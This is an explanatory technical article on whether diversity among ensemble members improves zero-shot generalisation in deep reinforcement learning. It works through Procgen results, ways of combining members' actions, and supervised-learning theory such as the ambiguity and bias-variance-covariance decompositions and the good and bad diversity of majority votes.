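# Diversity among ensemble members and generalisation to unseen states in deep reinforcement learning

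## Ensembles of policies and the problem of unseen states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. These networks often perform well in the situations they trained in but poorly in new ones that a person would consider much the same. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, a standard way to improve reliability is to train several models, make sure they differ, and combine their outputs, so that correct answers from some can outweigh the mistakes of others. An ensemble of policies applies this method to agents. Whether an ensemble helps in states the agent never trained on is a separate question from whether making its members differ more helps further, but experiments often test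 both at once.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In the video game Maze, a mouse must find a single piece of cheese. Maze is one of 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI to test agents (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The state is the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese at one moment. The actions are moving up, down, left and right. The reward is 10 when the mouse reaches the cheese and nothing before that. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

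The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

$$\text{return} = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With Procgen's usual value of 0.999, reaching the cheese after 20 steps gives a return of about 9.8, and reaching it after 200 steps gives about 8.2, so shorter routes give higher returns.

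A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$. At a junction, it might give 0.7 to turning left and 0.3 to turning right. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return. Most of the experiments on Procgen use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that moves the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

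The states, actions, reward and rules for moving between states together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Contexts and the test on new ones

An agent that trains in one maze only has to learn one route, so testing for anything more requires a collection of mazes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes (2015)* formalised this idea as a set of contexts, each of which determines its own decision process. In Maze, the context is the layout, which stays fixed during an episode and may change before the next.

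Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test. The agent trains only in a chosen set of contexts. Researchers then measure its return in other contexts, with no further training, which is why they call the result zero-shot generalisation. The generalisation gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training contexts}) - R(\pi, \text{test contexts})$$

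where $R$ is the expected return, averaged over contexts. A small gap proves little by itself. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. The return in the new contexts has to stand beside the gap.

Procgen is the most common benchmark for this test. A seed number completely determines each level, including its layout, backgrounds and enemy positions. The agent receives a small colour image and picks one of 15 actions. It trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting. It then plays levels from the full range of seeds, which includes the training levels but is so large that the overlap hardly matters.

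The table gives PPO's results in five games. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) measured them in the easy setting over ten training runs in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The last column comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a policy with its image blanked out to find the score an agent can reach without seeing the game.

| Game | Training levels | New levels | Gap | Policy without an image |
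|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 5 |

Heist and StarPilot have similar generalisation gaps, but the gaps mean different things. In StarPilot the agent keeps most of its skill on new levels, while in Heist, a maze with locks and keys, it does worse than an agent that sees nothing. Keshari (2026) found much the same in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, using the return of random play on the same levels as the baseline. After 25 million steps, the Heist agents scored 6.94 on training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, and 3.00 on new levels, compared with 3.15 for random play. An ensemble that raises the Heist score from 2.5 to 3.5 has therefore improved on PPO without showing any skill at Heist.

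Generalising to unseen levels remains difficult. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics (2026)* still uses the 200-level protocol. Its PPO baseline averages 0.33 on new levels and its own method 0.40, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score an agent gets without seeing the image and 1 is roughly the best achievable. Maze and Heist are among the games that remain hard.

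### How a policy comes to memorise levels

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation (2018)*, agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored below a random policy on others. Training on more levels helps, but agents can need a great many. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning (2018)* reports a sizeable gap between training and test performance in a maze game even after training on 20,000 mazes, and Cobbe and colleagues needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in Procgen.

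Cobbe and colleagues also ran a version in which every episode used the same levels in the same order. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the test scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Raileanu and Fergus explain one way this happens, using two levels of the platform game Ninja. The opening scenes of both levels require the same action, moving right. A trained agent finishes the level with a black background in 24 steps and the one with a blue background in 50. PPO trains its network both to choose actions and to predict the return that will follow. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount of 0.999, the correct predictions are about 9.76 and 9.51. Only the background in the opening scene accounts for this difference, so the network learns to use it to predict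 the return. Since the same features are also used to choose actions, the policy comes to depend on a colour that has no meaning in a new level.

A policy can also fail on new levels without relying on any accidental cue. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been the better strategy. The map does show where the otters are, but the robot hasn't trained on enough maps to read every new one. Its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it. Much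 of the case for ensembles is that policies trained in different ways might read the new map differently, and their disagreement would at least reveal this uncertainty.

### Where different members come from

Two copies of the same network with the same training produce the same policy, so combining them changes nothing. Researchers have several ways to make ensemble members differ.

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to start each network from different random weights. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) use only this method in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They train one agent, train several new networks to copy its actions on the same data, and average the copies' outputs.

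Another way to make the members differ is to train each one on its own sample of the training contexts. Ghosh and colleagues draw levels at random, with replacement, from the 200 training levels. A sample of 200 draws contains about 127 different levels, so each member misses some levels that others have seen. This is called bagging in supervised learning. Members can also be trained with different algorithms or taken from different points in one training run.

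All of these leave the differences between members to chance. Researchers can instead encourage differences directly by adding a diversity term to the training loss, which rewards members for giving different probabilities to the actions in the same state. Researchers choose the term's strength, and setting it too high rewards members for choosing worse actions merely because the others chose the good one. The method of Ghosh and colleagues instead penalises members that stray from the combined policy, so researchers disagree about whether to increase or reduce diversity.

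### Combining the members

Suppose that three members face a junction in a maze with three ways out. Mean aggregation averages their probabilities:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

where $K$ is the number of members. A majority vote looks only at the action that each member rates highest.

| | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
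| Member 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mean aggregation | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Votes | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The vote sends the mouse left, but the average favours right because members 1 and 2 only slightly prefer left, while member 3 strongly prefers right. Unlike the vote, the average takes the strength of each preference into account. Which method is better depends on whether confidence is informative in a state that no member has seen, where a network can assign a very high probability to the wrong action.

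Ghosh and colleagues instead take the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescale the results to sum to 1, which here gives 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. An action therefore remains possible as long as one member supports it. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents (2025)* describes voting and averaging as the common choices and lists rank voting and rules that add or multiply the members' probabilities as alternatives. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, mean aggregation averages the actions themselves, which can turn two good actions into a bad one.

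When an average beats a vote, or loses to it, the cause may be the rule for choosing actions and have little to do with the ensemble's members. An agent can draw an action at random in proportion to its probabilities or always take the most probable one, and in a vote every member does the latter. Keshari tested both rules on single policies. On new levels of the game Miner, agents that drew their actions scored 5.93, the same agents taking the most probable action scored 0.60, and random play scored 1.17. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89.

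### Ensembles of policies and ensembles of value functions

Much of the literature on ensembles in reinforcement learning concerns value functions, which estimate future return, rather than policies. The most common value function, the Q-function, estimates the return that follows from taking a certain action in a certain state. *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Suganthan and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train several Q-functions. One method uses the smallest estimate, because a single Q-function tends to overestimate the return. Another uses several estimates to decide which actions to explore more.

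Q-function ensembles combine predictions of a number that has one correct value for a given policy. This is close to ordinary supervised learning, where theory explains well why averaging helps. A policy instead outputs a choice, and a state may have several equally good choices. Success with an ensemble of Q-functions is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble of policies will work, even when papers on both use the terms "ensemble" and "diversity".

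### The claim and the comparisons that test it

In *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022) present Ensemble Proximal Policy Optimization (EPPO), which trains several policies together with a diversity term. They write that this term "helps to generalize to unseen states and promotes exploration". Their unseen states come from stock-market data for months after the training period, rather than from a new environment such as an unfamiliar maze.

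Testing the claim takes three comparisons.

Comparing an ensemble with a single policy shows whether having several members helps at all, but the comparison is fair only if the single policy gets the same resources. If four members each train for 25 million steps, the single policy should train for 100 million. It should also have a similar number of parameters, because Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalise better on Procgen. Doubling the channels in each layer of their network roughly quadruples its parameters, so the natural comparison for a four-member ensemble is one network of double width. Yang and colleagues gave the competing methods roughly as many parameters as the ensemble and the same number of training samples.

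To isolate the effect of a diversity term, researchers must compare an ensemble trained with the term to one trained without it. The number of members, the algorithm and the rule for combining members must stay the same, and the researchers must also measure whether the term made the members more different. An ensemble outperforming a single policy does not show that the term helps, since random initialisation already makes members differ.

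The remaining comparison is between either kind of ensemble and a single policy trained on more varied data. That data can include more contexts, as when Cobbe and colleagues raised the number of levels to 10,000, or more kinds of state within the same contexts, such as the mouse in corners of the maze that a good player never visits. Weltevrede and colleagues' theory predicts separate gains from adding ensemble members and from copying the agent on a wider set of states. They use "diverse" to describe the data, whereas Yang and colleagues use it to describe the policies.

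In reinforcement learning these influences are hard to separate, because a policy's actions determine which states it trains on. Members that differ more will visit more states if they act during training, so a better score on unseen states could come from combining different members' decisions or from the wider experience they gathered. Both effects appear in the quotation from Yang and colleagues. One way to tell them apart is to train every version on the same fixed set of recorded states, so that the diversity term can change the members but not their data.

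## What theory proves about diversity in supervised ensembles

Diversity is easier to study in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning, because every input has a correct answer and the members' outputs do not change the data they train on. When an ensemble predicts a number by averaging its members' predictions, an exact formula gives the benefit of their differences. A similar formula exists for majority voting, but with voting, more disagreement can make the ensemble worse.

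### The ambiguity decomposition

The formula for averages comes from Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). For one input, let $y$ be the correct number, $f_k$ the prediction of member $k$, and $\bar f$ the average of the $K$ predictions. A member's error is its distance from the ensemble plus the ensemble's distance from the target:

$$f_k - y = (f_k - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

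Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f - y)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because the members' deviations from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$\underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2}_{\text{mean member error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

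Suppose the target is 1.0 and three members predict 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.15. The ensemble predicts 1.1. The members' squared distances from that prediction are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.14. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01, which is the square of 1.1 − 1.0.

Ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members. This follows from algebra alone, with no assumptions about how the members were trained or where the input came from, so it also holds on unseen inputs. However, a single good member can still beat the ensemble. If the true value is 1.0 and the members predict 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the ensemble's squared error is 0.054 and the best member's is zero.

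It is tempting to conclude that moving the members apart improves the ensemble. Changing the three predictions shows that it may or may not:

| Predictions (target 1.0) | Mean member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| 0.4, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.000 |
| 0.4, 1.2, 1.7 | 0.297 | 0.287 | 0.010 |
| 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 | 0.280 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
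| 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Moving the outer members to 0.4 and 1.4 removes the ensemble's error. Moving them to 0.4 and 1.7 doubles the ambiguity but leaves the ensemble's error unchanged, because the mean member error rises by as much as the ambiguity does. Moving only the highest member, from 1.5 to 1.8, raises the ambiguity and makes the ensemble's error four times as large. Three identical members that predict 1.1 have the same ensemble error as the original three, with no ambiguity.

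More ambiguity therefore helps only if the mean member error rises by less than the ambiguity does. Krogh and Vedelsby state this condition in a parenthesis just before they write "We want the networks to disagree!" *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, uses the same condition to interpret its regression results.

They also pointed out that ambiguity does not depend on the correct answer, so researchers can measure it on inputs without labels. Since the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the mean member error on an input is at least as large as the ambiguity. Low ambiguity does not show that the members are accurate, because they may all be wrong in the same way. Krogh and Vedelsby note that when an ensemble has a strong bias, its networks learn very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set.

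Krogh and Vedelsby then tried to increase the ambiguity by holding out a different set of examples from each network's training data. This left each network with less data, which would raise the members' own errors, but they conjectured that the ambiguity would rise more. When five small networks learned a square wave from 200 examples, holding out 40 per network gave about the same ensemble error as holding out none. In their other experiments, holding out examples sometimes gave a lower error and sometimes a higher one.

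### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes members that already exist. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, worked out the error to expect from a training procedure. Imagine training the whole ensemble many times, each time with new data from the same source and new random starting weights. A member's bias is the gap between its average prediction over these repetitions and the correct answer. Its variance is the average squared distance of its predictions from that average. The covariance of two members measures how far they stray in the same direction in the same repetition. The expected squared error of the ensemble is:

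$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - y)^2\big] = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \frac{1}{K}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\,\overline{\text{cov}}$$

The bars mark averages over the members or, for covariance, over pairs of members. Noise in the correct answers adds another term that no model can remove. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, note that Markowitz published an equivalent formula in 1952 for financial portfolios, where owning many shares reduces risk only to the extent that their prices don't move together.

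Adding members shrinks the variance term but not the covariance. This is easiest to see when all members have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The covariance is then $\rho\sigma^2$, and the variance of the average is:

$$\text{variance of the ensemble} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{K}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation $\rho$ | 1 member | 5 members | 20 members | Infinitely many |
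|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When the correlation between members is 0.8, going from five members to infinitely many reduces the variance only from 0.84 to 0.80. Keeping five members and lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces the variance from 0.84 to 0.44. This is the best theoretical reason to make members differ, and to prefer a few different members to many similar ones.

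The reasoning assumes that $\sigma^2$ and the bias stay fixed, but a method that pushes members apart may change both. Suppose a diversity term lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises each member's variance from 1 to 1.5. The five-member ensemble's variance then rises from 0.84 to 1.02. For members of the same architecture, *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) gives the expected ambiguity as $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(K-1)/K$, which triples here from 0.16 to 0.48. A researcher who tracked only the correlation or the ambiguity would think the diversity term had worked.

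### The overfitting that averaging leaves in place

Suppose the members train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds. Given the data, their training runs are independent, so any correlation between their predictions comes from the data. The $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ part of the variance comes from the seeds, and averaging over more members shrinks it towards zero. The $\rho\sigma^2$ part is how much the average prediction over seeds varies when the training set changes, and it remains however many members the ensemble has.

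*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) derives this correlation for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, each grown with added randomness. It also proves that the correlation is never negative, so this randomness can make members less alike but cannot make their errors systematically opposite.

Averaging reduces errors that vary between training runs but keeps the overfitting that the members share. For example, if every network trained on the Ninja levels learns the same false cue from the background colour, their average will still contain it.

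Bagging trains each member on a different sample, which reduces the correlation between members but doesn't eliminate it. O'Connell (2026) shows that the covariance in a random forest has a floor that remains even with infinitely many trees. Part of this floor arises because different trees reuse the same training examples. The rest arises because independently grown trees tend to discover similar rules, even when they share no examples. If policies behave the same way, members trained on entirely separate levels would still make some of the same mistakes.

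*When do Random Forests work?* (2025) proves that a forest has the same bias as any one of its trees, while its variance is roughly a tree's variance multiplied by the correlation between trees. Random forests lower this correlation by considering only a random subset of features at each split. But a tree that cannot consider the best split may have higher bias, which averaging does not reduce.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects on California house prices. A single tree with a maximum depth of 8 had a mean squared error of 0.47. Averaging 30 such trees, each trained on its own sample, reduced the error to 0.35. Thirty trees of unlimited depth reached 0.30, and a random forest reached 0.28. Bias accounted for about 0.28 of the 0.30 error of the unlimited-depth trees, so adding more trees could hardly have reduced it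 further.

Ensembles whose members make different systematic errors are an exception. Wood and colleagues prove that an ensemble of different kinds of model has lower bias than its members have on average. Different architectures or learning algorithms can bring this benefit, but new random seeds do not, because copies of one model trained in the same way have the same average prediction.

### Rewarding ambiguity in the training loss

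Since the ambiguity decomposition is exact, researchers can build a diversity term directly from it. Brown and colleagues consider a loss that subtracts some multiple $\kappa$ of the ambiguity from the mean member error. Replacing the mean member error by its two parts shows what such a loss does:

$$\text{mean member error} - \kappa \cdot \text{ambiguity} = \text{ensemble error} + (1-\kappa)\cdot\text{ambiguity}$$

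At $\kappa = 0$ each member trains alone, and the loss penalises ambiguity in full. The penalty shrinks as $\kappa$ rises and vanishes at $\kappa = 1$, where the ensemble trains as if it were one large network. Above 1 the loss rewards ambiguity, and members can lower the loss without limit by moving apart around the same average. In the earlier example, with a target of 1.0, moving the predictions from 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5 to 0.4, 1.2 and 1.7 lowers the loss at $\kappa = 2$ from −0.13 to −0.28 without changing the ensemble's prediction.

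The value of $\kappa$ also determines which way each member moves. At $\kappa = 0$, the member that predicts 0.6 moves up towards the target and the other two move down. At $\kappa = 1$, all three receive the same correction. Because the ensemble's prediction of 1.1 is too high, even the member at 0.6 moves down, which improves the ensemble but makes that member worse. At $\kappa = 0.5$, that member moves up, but more slowly than at $\kappa = 0$.

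Brown and colleagues show that this loss is equivalent to negative correlation learning, an existing method that penalises members for deviating from the ensemble in the same direction. They also derive an upper limit on the penalty's strength for a broad class of regression models. Diversity terms for policies usually reward some other difference, such as the KL divergence between action probabilities, and the algebra above does not establish a safe strength for them.

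### Majority votes

When a classification ensemble takes a majority vote, it is either right or wrong on each input. The ambiguity decomposition then no longer applies, and neither does its guarantee that the ensemble is at least as good as its average member.

In a two-class task, the accuracy of a majority vote among three members that are each right on 70% of inputs depends on how their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. If no two members ever err on the same input, at least two are right on every input, so the vote is always right. The vote is least accurate when every error is shared by exactly two members. Their 90 errors per 100 inputs then make the majority wrong on 45 inputs, so the vote is right only 55% of the time.

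| How the errors fall | Pairwise disagreement | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Errors always in pairs | 30% | 0% | 15% | 55% |
| Independent errors | 42% | 14.7% | 6.3% | 78.4% |
| No two members err together | 60% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Pairwise disagreement is how often two members choose different classes, averaged over all pairs and inputs. When identical members are replaced by members that err in pairs, disagreement rises from 0% to 30% and the vote's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, although each member's accuracy is unchanged. The same disagreement can also occur with a much higher accuracy. If the members are identical on half of the inputs and never err together on the other half, disagreement is again 30%, but the vote is right 85% of the time.

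The two columns in the middle of the table come from Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*. They measured how often members disagree with the majority, separately for inputs where the majority is right and inputs where it is wrong:

$$\text{vote error} = \text{mean member error} - \text{good diversity} + \text{bad diversity}$$

Good diversity is the share of members that disagree with the vote when the vote is right, and bad diversity is the share that disagree when it is wrong, both averaged over all inputs. For independent errors, the formula gives a vote error of 30% − 14.7% + 6.3% = 21.6%, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time.

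Brown and Kuncheva explain the difference in terms of wasted votes. With three members, a correct vote is wasted when all three are right, since two would have been enough, or when only one is right and the other two outvote it. If the members' accuracy is fixed, so is the total number of correct votes, and the ensemble does best when those votes form narrow majorities for the right answer.

For an odd number $K$ of equally accurate members, the majority vote's error can be as high as $2K/(K+1)$ times the error of a single member. With three members this factor is 1.5, so an error of 30% can become 45%. The factor approaches 2 as $K$ grows, so a large ensemble of members that are each 70% accurate could be right anywhere from about 40% to 100% of the time.

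Independent errors help only if the members are right often enough. Wood and colleagues note that if each member is right more than half the time, a majority vote with independent errors is at least as good as a single member. If three members with independent errors are each right only 40% of the time in a two-class task, their majority vote is right 35.2% of the time. Accuracy may well fall below half on unseen inputs, and the independence that helps on familiar inputs would then make the vote worse than a single member.

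A simulation by Brown and Kuncheva also shows why the gain from voting is a poor measure of an ensemble. They divided a square into a tilted checkerboard and classified its points with ensembles of up to 1,001 random straight lines. When the lines were only slightly better than chance, good and bad diversity were both larger, and voting improved more on the average member. Ensembles drawn from a pool of more accurate lines improved less but had lower error. Didaci, Fumera and Roli later extended good and bad diversity to tasks with more than two classes in *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*.

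### Other losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Squared error and voting error treat diversity so differently that it is not obvious which of them cross-entropy resembles. Wood and colleagues showed that an exact decomposition exists for a whole family of losses, the Bregman divergences, which includes squared error and KL divergence. Each member of the family comes from a convex function $\phi$ and measures the gap between that function and its tangent:

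$$B(y, q) = \phi(y) - \phi(q) - \phi'(q)(y - q)$$

With $\phi(q) = q^2$ this is the squared error $(y-q)^2$. For any such loss $\ell$:

$$\ell(y, \bar q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell(y, q_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell(\bar q, q_k)$$

The last term is a generalised ambiguity, which again depends only on the members' outputs. The equation holds only if the combined prediction $\bar q$ is the one with the smallest average loss to the members' predictions. For squared error, this is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, it is the geometric mean, in which the ensemble multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the $K$-th root and rescales the results to sum to 1. Averaging the raw scores that the networks convert into probabilities gives the same answer.

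Wood and colleagues illustrate this combination with two members that give an event probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. Suppose the event is rain. The geometric mean gives 0.897 and the ordinary average 0.835. The losses are:

| Outcome | Mean member loss | Loss of the geometric mean | Loss of the ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.194 | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| No rain | 2.355 | 2.271 | 1.802 |

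The geometric mean reduces the loss by about 0.085 relative to the members' mean loss whether or not it rains, and this reduction is the ambiguity. The ordinary average reduces it by about 0.01 if it rains and 0.55 if it does not. The ordinary average therefore protects best against a member that is confident and wrong, because the more cautious member keeps some probability on the other outcome. Wood and colleagues prove that the ordinary average is never worse than the members' mean loss, but the size of the reduction depends on the correct answer as well as on how much the members differ.

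*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) overlooks this difference. It averages probability forecasts from several AI models and uses the ambiguity decomposition to explain their combined accuracy, which is correct for squared error. It then extends the claim to the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, and concludes that the gain from averaging equals the members' disagreement for every Bregman loss. With an ordinary average, this equality holds only for squared error.

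Taking the expectation over repeated training gives a general version of the earlier formula:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Here diversity means the expected ambiguity. It always reduces the loss if bias and variance stay the same. Because of that condition, Wood and colleagues warn against trying to maximise diversity. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, adds that methods for increasing diversity often change bias and variance as well. If the members differ only through random samples and seeds, diversity cannot exceed their average variance.

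Diversity can be a misleading guide to how much an ensemble improves on its members. When Wood and colleagues changed only the number of trees in an ensemble, diversity explained more than 99% of the variation in how far the ensemble's classification error fell below the trees' average. When they kept ten trees and changed their depth, diversity explained about 59%, because depth also changes each tree's bias and variance.

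No exact decomposition of this kind exists for 0–1 loss, which counts a wrong class as 1 and a right class as 0. Suppose 60% of the members choose class A, 40% choose class B, and the ensemble chooses A. If A is correct, the members' average error is 0.4 and the ensemble's is 0, a gain of 0.4. If B is correct, the members' average error is 0.6 and the ensemble's is 1, a loss of 0.4. The members' outputs are the same in both cases, so no measure that uses only those outputs can show whether the ensemble gains or loses, or by how much. If the ensemble chose B instead, it would gain or lose 0.6, again depending on the correct class. Wood and colleagues use this example to prove that, under 0–1 loss, the effect of diversity depends on the correct labels no matter how the members are combined.

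Their diversity term starts from an exact split of the loss into noise, bias and variance, but they left open which losses allow one. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) shows that, among continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction is exactly right, the only ones that do are Bregman divergences and versions of them in which an invertible function first transforms the predictions and labels. Absolute error and 0–1 loss do not qualify, so the exact decompositions that researchers sought for them do not exist.

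Before these proofs, researchers had proposed dozens of diversity measures for classifiers. Wood and colleagues describe a 2003 comparison by Kuncheva and Whitaker in which no measure predicted ensemble accuracy better than the others. Action disagreement between policies also uses only the members' outputs, so in a state with one correct action, it cannot show whether the members that disagree with the majority are right.

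## What experiments on supervised ensembles found

Training ensemble members to differ helps only if each member loses little accuracy, and that loss has to be measured in experiments. Yang and colleagues' diversity term improved results on later market data. They wrote that this matched findings in supervised learning that diversity among models reduces variance, alleviates overfitting and improves generalisation, but the paper they cite for those findings did not measure diversity.

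### The paper behind the claim

Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002), in *Ensembling Neural Networks*, asked whether someone who has trained twenty networks should combine all of them. For regression, they wrote the squared error of a simple average of $N$ networks as:

$$E = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the product of the errors of networks $i$ and $j$, averaged over inputs, so $C_{ii}$ is network $i$'s own squared error. Suppose networks 1 and 2 each have a squared error of 0.10, with $C_{12} = 0.02$. Network 3 has a squared error of 0.40, and its errors are unrelated to the others', so $C_{13}$ and $C_{23}$ are zero. Averaging all three gives an error of 0.64/9 = 0.071, while averaging the first two gives 0.24/4 = 0.060. The ensemble is better without network 3, even though that network differs most from the others.

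Zhou and colleagues trained 20 small networks, each with one hidden layer of five units, on random samples of the training data. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best, to search for the weight to give each network so that the ensemble had the lowest error on a validation sample. They kept the networks whose weight exceeded 0.05 and combined their outputs by unweighted average or vote. They tested the method on ten regression tasks, with data generated from known functions, and ten classification tasks from a public repository. The table gives the average error relative to that of a single network, which is set to 1.

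| Ensemble | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Selected networks, equal weights | 0.337 | 0.706 |
| Selected networks, evolved weights | 0.337 | 0.806 |
| All 20 networks, evolved weights | 0.336 | 0.707 |

The selected ensembles contained 3.7 networks on average in regression and 7.1 in classification. They did significantly better than ordinary bagging in seven of the regression tasks and five of the classification tasks.

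Zhou and colleagues' results support part of what Yang and colleagues took from them, that combining networks reduces variance. Bagging did so in all twenty tasks. But Zhou and colleagues neither computed how much the members of an ensemble differed nor compared more diverse ensembles with less diverse ones. Their algorithm selected networks by the ensemble's error, which depends on the members' accuracy as well as their differences. They deliberately increased "diversity" only between whole ensembles, which they trained on smaller samples to estimate bias and variance. They mention overfitting mainly to explain the 0.806 in the table, where they used the evolved weights both to select networks and to combine them.

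### Ten measures of diversity compared

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested whether more diverse ensembles are more accurate. They used ten diversity measures from the literature, all based only on whether each member was right or wrong on each input. For a pair of members, the disagreement measure is the share of inputs on which one is right and the other wrong, and the double-fault measure is the share on which both are wrong. The Q statistic ranges from −1 for members that err on different inputs to 1 for members that err on the same ones, and is 0 on average for independent members.

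Four experiments measured rank correlations, which compare the order of the ensembles by diversity with their order by performance. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Experiment | Performance measure | Size of the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated votes of 3, 5 or 9 members, with diversity spread over a wide range | Gain over the best member | 0.94 to 0.99 |
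| All 563 possible ensembles of three members that are each right on 18 of 30 inputs | Gain over a single member | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers for breast cancer data, each with its own share of the features | Gain over the best member, by majority vote | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Nine bagged or randomly generated classifiers on two further data sets | Ensemble accuracy | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

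The correlations are high only in the first experiment, which Kuncheva and Whitaker designed to be favourable. In it, all members had about the same accuracy, every pair had about the same Q, and the ensembles covered nearly the full range of Q. Classifiers trained on real data tend to make similar mistakes, so their diversity varies over a much narrower range. The gains from voting were also small in the breast cancer data, and diversity measures may not reflect such small gains.

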